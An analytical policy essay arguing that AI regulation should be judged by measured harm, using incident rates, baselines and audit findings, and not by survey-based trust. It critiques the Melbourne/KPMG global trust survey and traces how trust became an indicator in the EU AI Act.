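# Replacing perceived trust with measured harm reduction as the outcome of AI governance

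## Trust, trustworthiness and harm as yardsticks for policy

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) tend to give two reasons for doing so. They want to keep AI systems from hurting people, through a crash, a wrong diagnosis or an unfair job rejection, and they want the public to trust the technology enough to use it. To judge whether a rule has worked, officials can survey the public about its trust in AI or try to find out whether the harms have become rarer. The survey is much easier, and surveyed trust has become a common way to judge AI policy. Replacing it with measured harm reduction would mean judging the same rules by things like injuries, audit findings and test results. The case for doing that rests on a few distinctions from philosophy and the study of regulation, most of them older than AI policy.

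### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution, and so to risk being harmed if it fails. Surveys record it as an attitude. Trustworthiness is whatever justifies that reliance, such as sound brakes, competent staff or honest accounts. It is a property of the system or institution and does not depend on whether anyone trusts it. Acceptance is a looser term than either, meaning willingness to approve of, tolerate or use a technology. Researchers measure it by surveying people or counting users.

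Suppose the brake on a lift in a ten-storey block of flats wears thin and nobody notices. The lift has become less trustworthy, but the residents trust it as much as before and ride it as often. Now suppose the brake is fine, but the newspaper reports that a lift has fallen in another town. The residents trust their lift less, though it hasn't changed, and those on the tenth floor still ride it because they have shopping to carry. Finally, suppose the landlord closes the stairs for painting. Journeys double within a week, though neither the brake nor anybody's opinion of it has changed. A survey of the residents would detect the effect of the newspaper story, and a count of journeys would detect the effect of closing the stairs, but neither would detect the worn brake.

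The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes two ways trust can be warranted. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. It can be one without the other. For example, a resident who has read a clean inspection certificate has good reason to ride the lift even if the inspector missed a worn brake. Similarly, an audit can give people good reason to trust a system without proving that it is safe.

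Philosophers mostly model trust on relations between people, and many think it involves the possibility of betrayal. People rely on an alarm clock, but it doesn't betray them if it fails to ring. By that standard, much of what pollsters call trust in AI is only reliance. The distinction matters little for judging policy, because people who rely on a system bear the consequences when it fails, whether or not their reliance counts as trust.

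### O'Neill on well-placed trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that public debate should focus on trusting only the trustworthy, rather than on increasing trust. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she challenged the common claims that trust has declined, that there should be more of it, and that society's task is to rebuild it. She called the wish for more trust "a stupid aim". People who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings, for example, would have done better to trust less. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) writes that sensible people also want to place their mistrust where it is deserved.

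Mistrust can also be misplaced. O'Neill's earlier lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives the example of parents who refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the diseases. A trust survey would have shown progress whether a campaign raised trust in that vaccine, which would have done good, or in Madoff, which would have done harm.

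O'Neill objects to polls about trust because in ordinary life people trust particular people to do particular things. Someone asked "Do you trust teachers?" could sensibly reply "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach small children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Pollsters leave out that detail. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures describe attitudes to whole professions, which are not tied to evidence in the way that a judgement about one doctor is. That judgement can be mistaken because it has to fit the evidence about that doctor. A general attitude to doctors doesn't, so it is easy to survey but a poor guide to who deserves trust.

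The polls are hard to interpret even as a record of attitudes. In the lecture, O'Neill read them as showing that public trust had generally fallen during the decades when institutions took on more and more targets, audits and inspections. In the later talk, she found little evidence in them of a decline.

On her account, trustworthiness consists of competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. An institution can be trustworthy and give outsiders evidence of it that they can use, but it can't rebuild trust directly, because other people choose whether to give it. Her example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without question. This makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which she counts as very good evidence that it is trustworthy.

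O'Neill acknowledges that trustworthiness is far harder to measure than trust, because the untrustworthy have good reason to hide what they are. Systems of accountability can also get in the way of the work itself. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. O'Neill concludes that research into whether accountability secures trustworthy performance would be far more useful than surveys of public trust, but far more difficult.

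Trust still matters, but even someone who cares a great deal about it has to measure how well the system performs, because the only way to tell whether trust is well placed is to compare it with independent evidence of that performance.

### Activities, behaviour and outcomes

Scholars of regulation reached a similar conclusion through more practical work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, contributed as an expert to a project on regulatory policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014). He sorts what an evaluator might measure into three levels: the regulator's own activities, such as rules adopted, money spent and inspections carried out; the behaviour of the regulated firms; and the outcome, meaning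 the state of the problem that prompted the rule.

Air pollution shows how the levels connect. A ministry writes a rule and hires inspectors, and power stations respond by fitting filters to their chimneys. The air then holds less sulphur dioxide and, if all goes well, fewer children have asthma attacks. Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. Power stations may ignore the inspectors or fit filters that do not work. A compliance indicator measures the behaviour, such as the share of power stations with filters, while an outcome indicator measures the problem, here children's asthma attacks.

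Coglianese (2023), in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance*, holds that the best indicators are almost always those that "measure the ultimate problem" a rule was meant to solve. The reasoning is that any earlier step in the causal chain has value only if it leads to solving that problem, and an evaluation should find out whether it does.

Coglianese (2012), in *Improving Regulatory Performance through Ex Post Evaluation*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, ranks net benefits first, ahead of harm alone. Net benefits are all the good effects of a rule minus all the bad ones, in a single unit. If the benefits can't be expressed in money, he would use the cost per unit of benefit, and failing that, the separate impacts on health, security and so on. Judging AI policy by harm alone could mislead, because a ban on a useful medical system would cut that system's harms to zero but might leave patients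 worse off.

Surveyed trust is an outcome in the sense that it lies outside the regulator, and evaluators sometimes call it a "perceptual outcome" to distinguish it from substantive ones such as illness. But a minister's speech or a scandal abroad can change it without any firm changing its behaviour. The OECD's *Measuring Regulatory Performance* (2012), a guide for officials who plan surveys of businesses and citizens, warns that perceptions depend on many things besides the quality of regulations, including trust in government, the state of the economy, prior expectations, dealings with front-line staff and media coverage. In many countries, it reports, surveys tended to show negative views of regulation while more fact-based measures showed improvement. This evidence comes mostly from programmes to cut red tape, so it does not establish how far trust and safety diverge, but it does show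 that a perception score can give the wrong impression of whether regulation is improving.

The same guide argues that perceptions matter because people who think well of the rules are more likely to respect and obey them, and businesses are more likely to invest. Trust can therefore also help cause good behaviour.

A gap in Coglianese's principle allows trust to count as an outcome in its own right, depending on what the rule was meant to do. If a legislature decides that the problem is needless fear of a safe and useful technology, then trust, or at least uptake, is close to the ultimate problem. Something like this reasoning helped make trust an official indicator for the European Union's AI Act. O'Neill's question still applies, because the fear is needless only if the technology is safe, and a survey of fearful people cannot establish that.

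### What the AI policy indexes count

The best-known indexes of AI policy mostly belong to the first of Coglianese's levels. The policy figures in Stanford University's AI Index track laws and legislative debates across dozens of countries. Georgetown University's AGORA catalogues more than 950 AI governance documents. An OECD index uses 28 indicators to measure how far governments have put the organisation's AI principles into practice. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks 195 governments on their readiness to use AI, which is a measure of prerequisites.

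Counts of AI laws and enforcement staff are useful for finding out which countries have legislated and which have the staff to enforce their laws, but a high count is not evidence of success. A country with twelve AI laws may have less harm than a country with two, or more, or the same amount. The World Bank publishes a score for "regulatory quality" in general, but it is based on perceptions of what governments are able to do, so it is still a measure of opinion.

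### What a claim of harm reduction needs

Judging policy by measured harm instead of perceived trust still leaves difficulties. The claim that a rule made AI safer is causal and needs four things to support it.

Measuring harm reduction requires defining which events to count. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss, or hazard, is one in which it could have. People who draw the line between the two in different places get different totals. In 2012 the energy regulator in Alberta, Canada, commissioned a review to compare the province's pipeline safety with that of other jurisdictions. The reviewers gave up on the comparison because each jurisdiction had its own rules about which leaks companies must report. Harm from a chatbot is a good deal vaguer than a pipeline leak, which is a fairly plain physical event in a mature industry.

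Measuring harm reduction also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could occur, such as miles driven, patients scanned or conversations held. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Suppose delivery robots in a city injure 40 pedestrians in a year, over one million deliveries. The city introduces a safety rule, and the next year the robots injure 60 people over three million deliveries. The number of injuries has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 40 per million deliveries to 20.

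Whether 20 is good depends on whether the baseline is the rate of harm without the robots or the rate without the rule. If couriers on bicycles injure 25 people per million deliveries, the robots have gone from being worse than the alternative to being slightly better. This comparison, which researchers also make between robotaxis and human drivers, helps the city decide whether to have robots at all. To judge the rule, the city would have to compare 20 with the robots' likely rate without it.

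That last quantity cannot be observed, and estimating it is most of the work. Suppose a neighbouring city with the same robots and no rule saw its rate fall from 40 to 28 injuries per million deliveries over the same period, because the manufacturer had improved the software. The first city's rate fell by 20 and the neighbour's by 12, so the rule reduced the rate by about 8, provided that the two cities' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This method is called difference-in-differences. Coglianese's essay ranks randomised experiments above it, because chance alone determines who falls under the rule, and ranks carefully matched case studies below it, for use when there is too little data for statistical analysis. The effects of voluntary schemes are especially hard to estimate, because the firms that sign up are often the ones that had already planned the safety work.

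Records of harm have the further problem that they also reflect changes in reporting. A rule that obliges companies to report injuries will reveal some that they previously kept to themselves, so recorded incidents can rise even if actual ones fall. This reporting effect can also work in reverse, because a company that learns a lower count brings less scrutiny may report fewer injuries.

Much of the work of measuring harm reduction is easier if regulators plan for it when drafting the rule. The Federal Reserve (2025) cites 2017 advice from the White House's regulatory office that agencies should write rules so that others can analyse their effects later, and should consider what data that will take. According to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, fewer than half of the organisation's members build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into new rules. If a law doesn't require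 robot operators to disclose how many deliveries they make, an evaluator five years later may know the number of injuries but be unable to calculate the rate per delivery.

### Warnings before the harm

Injuries and deaths are lagging indicators, recorded only after the damage is done, while leading indicators are meant to give warning. National regulators of offshore oil and gas have agreed on common definitions for both, and count gas releases as well as deaths and injuries. A gas leak that never ignites hurts nobody, but a platform with many leaks is probably heading for an explosion.

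Near misses count as warnings, and so do two measures common in AI policy, audit findings and evaluation results. An audit finding is what an examiner concludes after checking a system or an organisation against stated criteria. An evaluation result is a score from testing a model under set conditions, usually before or apart from real use. Both can arrive early enough to prevent harm. For rare and enormous harms, they may be the only measures available, because there are no past disasters to count until the first one happens.

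The usefulness of a warning, though, depends on how closely it is linked to the harm. Regulators can use sulphur dioxide levels to guide policy because medical research links the gas to asthma. Few AI tests have evidence that strong behind them so far, and a developer can improve a test score without making the product safer to use.

Anyone told that an AI rule has worked can therefore ask five things:

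- What is the count a count of: injuries, complaints, failed tests, published audits, opinions?
- Over what exposure did those events occur, and does anybody know it?
- What is the baseline, and is it the world without the system or the world without the rule?
- Who does the counting, and what do they stand to lose from a high number?
- What did the rule itself change, once better technology, wider use and fuller reporting have had their share of the credit?

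## The Melbourne and KPMG survey: what a trust score measures and what changes it

In the winter of 2024–25, a University of Melbourne team working with the international accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about artificial intelligence. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported that 46% were willing to trust it. The survey was the fourth in a series that began in Australia in 2020. It is large and open about its methods, so carelessness is unlikely to be the reason it is a poor measure for policy.

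### Who answered, and who paid

The researchers recruited respondents from the online panels of Dynata, a survey company, and collected between 1,001 and 1,098 responses in each country. They matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, checked the translated questions by having them translated back, and removed people who rushed or failed attention tests.

In eight countries, the panels underrepresented people over 65. In Slovenia, they made up 11% of the sample when they should have made up 27%. Education is a bigger problem, because graduates trust AI more than other people do and online panels in poorer countries include a large share of graduates. In the Indian sample, 87% had a university degree, as did 82% in the Egyptian sample, compared with 31% in the German one. Gillespie and colleagues repeated their comparisons with age and education held constant,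 and the differences between countries remained. This is somewhat reassuring, but the adjustment for India relies on roughly 130 people without a degree.

The global figure also gives each country about the same weight, whatever its population. Weighting each country equally, 30 advanced economies averaging 39% and 17 emerging ones averaging 57% give about 46%. Estonia counts about as much as India, where 76% were willing to trust AI, or China, where 68% were. A figure weighted by population would probably be considerably higher.

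KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the research, partly through a Chair in Trust that the university runs in partnership with KPMG Australia. The researchers state that they worked independently. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject. In the university's press release for the study, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, KPMG's global head of AI, David Rowlands, openly linked the findings to the firm's "Trusted AI" work, which aims to make trust "not only tangible but measurable for clients". Nothing suggests that this interest distorted the answers. The researchers asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party, a type of service that accounting firms sell, came last of eight options with 74%, compared with 86% for the right to keep one's data out of the system.

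### How the answers become 46%

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects: generative AI, which produces text or images on request; AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients; AI that helps managers hire and promote; or AI in general. Respondents read a short description of their subject, then answered seven items about trust on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". The items covered their willingness to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", to share information about themselves with one, and simply to trust it. These items fit the definition of trust as a willingness to be exposed to failure more closely than those in most polls.

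Gillespie and colleagues count anyone at "somewhat willing" or above as willing to trust AI. By that measure, 46% of people are willing, 19% are in the middle ("neither willing nor unwilling"), and 35% are unwilling. They combine the last two groups and describe 54% of people as "wary". The press release described more than half of people globally as "unwilling to trust AI", although only 35% had given an unwilling answer.

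The study's other headline finding is that 72% of people accept the use of AI, although only 46% trust it. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted the middle answer on each scale. Respondents rated their acceptance as "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "highly" or "completely", and the 72% includes the 39% who chose "moderately". The 46% excludes people who chose the middle answer on the trust scale.

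| Treatment of the middle answer | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 46% | 72% |
| Positive on both scales | 65% | 72% |
| Not positive on either scale | 46% | 33% |

In the last row, more people trust AI than accept it. The two scales use different words, so no row is the correct one. But with the same survey answers, a government that promised majority acceptance of AI could meet its target or miss it by 17 points, depending on which row it used.

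Randomly assigning respondents to different categories of AI partly answers O'Neill's objection that nobody can say whether they trust teachers without asking "To do what?" Trust was 52% for AI in healthcare, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI in hiring and promotion. But the healthcare category still doesn't distinguish between a system that reads scans well and one that reads them badly.

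Gillespie and colleagues used a separate set of nine items to measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning whether people think AI systems are accurate, helpful, safe and ethically sound. On average 58% of people agreed, with more confidence in the technical ability of AI (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%). These figures measure opinions about the systems' properties, not the properties themselves. In Egypt 72% agreed that AI systems are safe and secure to use, compared with about a third in Finland. People in both countries can use much the same chatbots, so the products are unlikely to be twice as safe in Egypt.

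### A fall in trust

Seventeen of the countries had also been surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between then and the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Worry rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues drew new samples for the second survey, so the figures show general trends rather than changes in individuals. The comparison also leaves out generative AI, which only the later survey covered.

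The drop in willingness to rely on AI seems to reflect more than a small shift across the cut-off. If nine people in a hundred had moved one step, from "somewhat willing" to "neither", the percentage would have fallen by nine points but the average score by only 0.09. The average fell from 4.3 to 4.0, so people must have moved further or in larger numbers.

The reason for the fall is less clear. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who used AI more learned its limits, including its tendency to produce false information, and now rely on it more carefully. If so, the fall is good news. It would be bad news if frightening headlines had put people off systems that were improving. The fall could also mean that the systems had become more dangerous. All three explanations would produce the same nine-point fall, and a government that had promised to raise trust would have to report failure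 in each case. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need to know how often the systems failed in 2022 and in 2024, which an opinion survey does not measure.

### Beliefs about laws that few people know of

The team also used a statistical model to find which other attitudes are associated with trust. Its coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread. A coefficient of 0.62 means that someone one standard deviation higher on a belief tends to be 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, with the other factors in the model held constant.

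| Belief or trait | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|
| Current laws are adequate, and institutions will use AI in the public interest | 0.62 |
| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI, training in it and confidence in using it | 0.11 |
| Concern about the risks of AI | −0.08 |

Gillespie and colleagues call these "drivers" of trust, but warn that self-reported answers collected at a single point in time can't establish causes. Someone who feels good about AI will probably give favourable answers throughout the questionnaire.

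The item with the largest coefficient measures what respondents believe about the law, so the coefficient does not show that good laws build trust. In the survey, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% agreed that the current rules and safeguards were sufficient. These figures imply that at least a quarter of respondents considered the rules sufficient without knowing of any. If the belief does cause trust, a ministry could raise its trust score by advertising a law without enforcing it.

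The survey gives an early hint of how a law affects these attitudes, but it doesn't test the European Union's AI Act, whose first obligations applied only from February 2025, after the survey had closed. The Act had entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the fieldwork. People in the countries it covers were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of any AI rules or to think them adequate.

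Trust in regulators also depends on politics. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners said they did, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Both groups live under the same federal agencies and laws, so how well those work cannot explain the 18-point gap.

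### Is AI safer where people trust it more?

The widest gap in trust in the Melbourne data is between emerging economies, such as India, Nigeria and Brazil, where trust is higher, and advanced ones, such as Germany, Japan and the United States. If trust were a rough guide to safety, AI should do less harm in the emerging economies. The survey didn't measure safety directly, but respondents reported what they feared and what had happened to them.

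| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| Accept its use | 84% | 65% |
| Concerned about its risks | 78% | 79% |
| Have experienced or observed harm from it | 46% | 40% |
| Have experienced or observed benefits from it | 82% | 65% |

Concern about risks is almost identical in the two groups, and reports of harm are slightly more common where trust is higher. The difference is larger for job losses, at 46% against 34%. These figures do not show that AI is more dangerous in emerging economies, because people there use it more (80% do so at least every few months, against 58%) and so have more chances to see something go wrong. The harm per use could be lower. The researchers also asked the questions about experience only of people who said they had experience of the application they were assigned, and just 18% of those assigned healthcare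 AI did. Respondents could also have counted harm they had only read about in a newspaper as "observed".

The trust gap follows benefits much more closely than harms. In the University of Melbourne press release, Gillespie attributes it to the greater relative benefits of AI for people in emerging economies and to its growing role in those economies' development. That is a sensible reason to trust something. A patient whose nearest specialist is two days away has more to gain from an imperfect diagnostic system than one with a hospital down the road. The gap therefore reflects people's alternatives, which matter a great deal for judging net benefit but don't show how often the system is wrong.

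### Reliance and mistakes at work

The survey's most useful items for judging harm get less prominence than trust does. The researchers asked 32,352 people with jobs about AI at work, including how they had used it. Sixty-six percent said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

In Coglianese's terms for regulation, failing to check is behaviour, and a mistake is much closer to an outcome. Neither answer depends on how the respondent feels about AI in the abstract. A company could act on either figure and check it against its own records.

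These percentages are still rough measures. Both include people who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% had relied on unchecked output and 31% had made mistakes because of AI. Anyone who has ever made such a mistake counts once, so a clerk who once misspelled a client's name counts the same as an engineer who gets a load calculation wrong every month. People can report only the mistakes they noticed, and some will not admit to those. There is also no baseline, because nobody asked respondents how many mistakes they made before they had AI, and they may well have made more. In organisations that use AI, 58% of employees said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10% said it had reduced it.

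The same part of the study contains the survey's strongest evidence against using trust as a target. Gillespie and colleagues modelled which factors are associated with "critical engagement", habits such as verifying output and considering a tool's limitations. Employees who trusted AI more engaged less critically (coefficient −0.24), with knowledge of AI and other factors held constant. The researchers conclude that organisations should avoid encouraging blind trust and should help employees match their trust to the technology's reliability.

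Trust also barely predicted how often employees used AI (0.05), whereas knowledge of AI and confidence in using it predicted frequent use well (0.46). Workplace governance, such as monitoring AI systems and making someone accountable for them, was associated with more checking (0.11) and slightly less use (−0.09). Both correlations are small and come from self-reports. But if governance does have these effects, a company that judged it by how much employees used AI would consider it a failure, even though staff were catching more errors.

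### Other surveys, and newer ones

The large surveys of 2026 ask different questions from the Melbourne survey, so they can't extend its trend. Pew and Gallup published results from 37 countries within a week of each other in September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the Pew survey, which covered more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that optimism about AI outweighs concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still look forward to it. Both surveys also found that worry is widespread in rich or Western countries, as the Melbourne team had.

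Optimism and anxiety about AI can rise together. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%. In the Melbourne data, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41% between 2022 and 2024. The surveys covered different countries and years and worded their questions differently, so it's impossible to say whether opinion reversed or the difference comes from the questions.

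Gallup (2026) found that 27% of US adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust in businesses differs from trust in AI systems, but an official could quote either as "trust in AI".

Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, has also been trying to build a standard set of questions for more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear and relevant in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. This is another reason for caution about the gap between emerging and advanced economies, even where the translation is good.

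### Raising trust while the system stays the same

Surveys show which attitudes occur together. In an experiment, researchers can keep the AI system fixed, vary something around it and see whether trust changes.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 people about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A certification label increased both their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The situations were hypothetical, so trust rose without any system becoming safer. The researchers also interviewed 12 people and concluded that labels could ease worries about data protection more readily than worries about how well a model performs. The extra trust is justified if a competent auditor backs the label, but otherwise the label has the most influence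 in high-stakes situations, where misplaced trust does the most harm.

Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI adviser that was about as accurate as they were. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's advice improved their performance, but explaining the advice did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. This matters for policy because a rule requiring AI systems to explain themselves sounds like a safety measure and would probably do well on a survey of acceptance.

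Longer explanations alone may raise people's trust in a chatbot. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

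These effects may be larger or smaller with today's AI, because Bansal and colleagues used advisers that were simple by current standards, and newer models have replaced the ones that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The experiments still show that trust can rise when performance doesn't, so a higher trust score doesn't prove that a system is safer.

The last experiment also suggests that trust data is more useful when people's beliefs about a system are compared with its performance. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and its users believe on average that it gets 85% right. If the developer makes the answers longer, the belief rises to 90%. If the developer instead has the model flag uncertain answers, the belief falls to 72%. A trust survey would count the first change as progress and the second as a setback, even though users overestimate the model's accuracy by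 20 points after the first and by only 2 after the second.

Few general surveys include a question that would allow this comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) comes fairly close by asking Americans how much of the time they think they can trust information generated by AI, from "almost all of the time" to "hardly ever". The answers are beliefs about a frequency, which researchers can measure, but they would need to ask the question about one product and one kind of task.

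### When trust is worth having

Distrust can hurt people too. In the Melbourne survey, 30% were unwilling to trust AI in healthcare. If a scan-reading system finds cancers that doctors miss, a patient who refuses it may die of one, and counts of AI incidents won't include that death because they cover only harm to people who use the systems. On this view, a policy that reduces AI's harms but leaves people too frightened to use it has only partly succeeded.

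The survey gives this argument some support. People who trust AI use it more often (a correlation of 0.48) and are more likely to approve of its use. But many people use AI without being willing to trust it, since 66% use AI tools at least every few months and only 46% are willing to trust AI. Even when distrust keeps patients from using a system, trust is a means to earlier diagnosis. A health ministry with a system known to help should ask patients why they refuse it, then judge its own success by how many cancers doctors find in time.

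Surveys can also reveal harm that nobody records. Among respondents with relevant experience of AI, 55% had experienced or observed a loss of human contact because of it, such as no longer being able to speak to a person in customer service. The figures were 54% for inaccurate results and 31% for bias or unfair treatment. Hardly anyone reports a missing customer service line to a regulator, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that AI was involved. Crime researchers have long used surveys to find offences that victims never reported to the police.

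A survey can be valuable as a warning. A sudden fall in trust among nurses who use a particular system would be a good reason to inspect it, although the inspection may find no problem. The most useful questions for this purpose are about experience rather than trust, and they could be much more specific. A survey designed to find unrecorded harm would include questions about what happened, when, how bad it was, and whether it happened to the respondent or to someone else.

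For online information, lost trust is itself part of the harm. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of people said they found it hard to trust information online because they couldn't tell whether it was real or AI-generated. If fakes lead people to doubt genuine recordings, they do harm even when nobody believes them. Restoring trust across the board would not fix this, because people would then believe the fakes too. A better measure is how well people can tell genuine material from false. Only 47% were confident that they could identify misinformation made by AI.

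The strongest argument for treating public attitudes as an outcome is that, in a democracy, people's consent to how others exercise power over them matters in itself. A hiring system might be accurate and fair by every test, and the people it judges might still object to a machine deciding their future. Evidence of safety would not resolve that objection, because it does not rest on a mistake about safety. For decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay, 45% of the Melbourne respondents preferred a split of 75% human and 25% AI, and only 2% wanted AI to decide alone. These preferences are about who should hold power, so a government would not be justified in ignoring them because the machines made few errors.

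A trust score is a poor measure of consent because people must know what they are agreeing to. In the survey, 47% of respondents were unaware that social media uses AI, though 90% used social media. Trust may also weaken the demand for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in AI companies and AI technologies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while people with more trust in government were more in favour of regulation. AI companies therefore have a reason to want people to trust them and their technologies, whether or not they deserve it. To measure consent, a government would do better to count how many people know when AI has helped to decide something about them, how many can refuse, and how many of those who object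 get a person to reconsider.

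## How trust became an official indicator in the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, spent three years arguing that Europeans would use more artificial intelligence if they trusted it more. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, it listed public trust in AI among the indicators for judging the law. It also planned to count serious incidents, both in total and as a share of AI systems in use. These indicators can conflict, for example if trust rises while incidents become more common. The final Act does not require its reviewers to examine either.

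### From ethics guidelines to an "ecosystem of trust"

The Commission's first AI strategy, published in April 2018, dealt mostly with investment and use. In the part on ethics and law, the Commission called for an environment of trust and accountability. The same year, it appointed 52 experts to advise on carrying out the strategy.

In April 2019 the experts published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes the guidelines' description of trust as the "bedrock of societies". The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it, including human oversight, privacy, technical safety and accountability. Most of these requirements, though, concern the systems themselves, and an examiner could check them without asking the public anything.

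The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 gave the requirements a second purpose beyond making AI systems safe and lawful, which was to increase people's trust in AI and their use of it. As Laux and colleagues recount, the White Paper called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and promised an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to use the technology. The rules could now fail even if they made systems safer, because the public might still not use them.

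### Mistrust as an economic problem

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, sets out six problems for the law to solve. The first two are risks to safety and to fundamental rights. The fifth is mistrust, which the Commission worried would slow AI development in Europe and make the EU economy less competitive.

The argument is that people who see AI repeatedly endanger safety or violate rights are unlikely to accept it. Businesses whose customers are reluctant then invest less, especially small firms, which have no well-known brand to reassure them. As a result, Europe uses less AI in hospitals, transport and commerce than would benefit it.

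If mistrust is a symptom of harm, a law that reduced harm would reduce mistrust too, and a trust survey would be a late and indirect measure of something officials could count directly. But the evidence the European Commission cites doesn't connect mistrust with harm. In a consumer survey covering nine EU countries, about 56% of respondents had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI. In another survey, only 12% of respondents in Sweden and Finland trusted private companies to deal with AI's ethical dilemmas. Among European companies, 65% said citizens' lack of trust was an obstacle to adopting AI, though fewer than 30% called it a major one. None of these figures measures how many people had seen AI hurt anyone, or had refused a product because of it.

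The Commission's discussion of mistrust includes no figure for its economic cost. The Commission does cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add €2.7 trillion to Europe's output by 2030, if Europe develops and distributes it in line with its present strengths. But that estimate covers everything AI could add, and the cost of mistrust would be only the part lost because customers are wary.

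Still, the argument led the European Commission to a clear prediction: once the law set requirements and authorities enforced them, citizens would develop trust, demand would rise and the EU's single market for AI would flourish. This is why trust later appeared as an indicator for the market and not for safety.

### The same reasoning in Canada, the United States and the OECD

Ashley Casovan, who now runs the AI Governance Center at the IAPP, a professional association, writes that public trust was the main motivation for the AI policy work she was involved in at the Canadian government. She recalls that an Ipsos survey in spring 2018 helped her team understand the problem it was trying to solve. The survey found that 51% of Canadians were sceptical of new technologies, including AI, and that support for AI fell as the stakes rose, for example in health care or decisions about jobs.

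The finding about stakes could support two different policies. Officials could treat people's greater wariness of AI where mistakes do more harm as sensible, and use the poll to decide where strict rules are most needed, or they could treat it as a problem and try to reduce it. Casovan's column for the IAPP leans towards the second. She notes the Melbourne survey's finding that 72% of people accept AI although 54% don't trust it, and asks readers to imagine how high acceptance would be if trust increased.

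In November 2020 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation for the White House, sent agencies a memorandum with ten principles for regulating AI. Public trust in AI was first, risk assessment fourth, benefits and costs fifth, and safety and security ninth. The order does not necessarily reflect importance, but the office reasoned, much as the Commission had, that the continued adoption of AI would depend heavily on public trust.

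The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) applies the idea to governments' own use of AI. In a 2025 survey, people rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. On average across member countries, 43% were confident of services better tailored to individual needs and 42% of lower costs, but only 35% of fair treatment and 32% of protection for personal information. The OECD labels the 35% who were confident of none of the six outcomes "very skeptical", a group that would include someone who answered 5, the neutral midpoint, to every question. As in the Melbourne survey, the headline figure depends partly on how the analysts classify undecided respondents.

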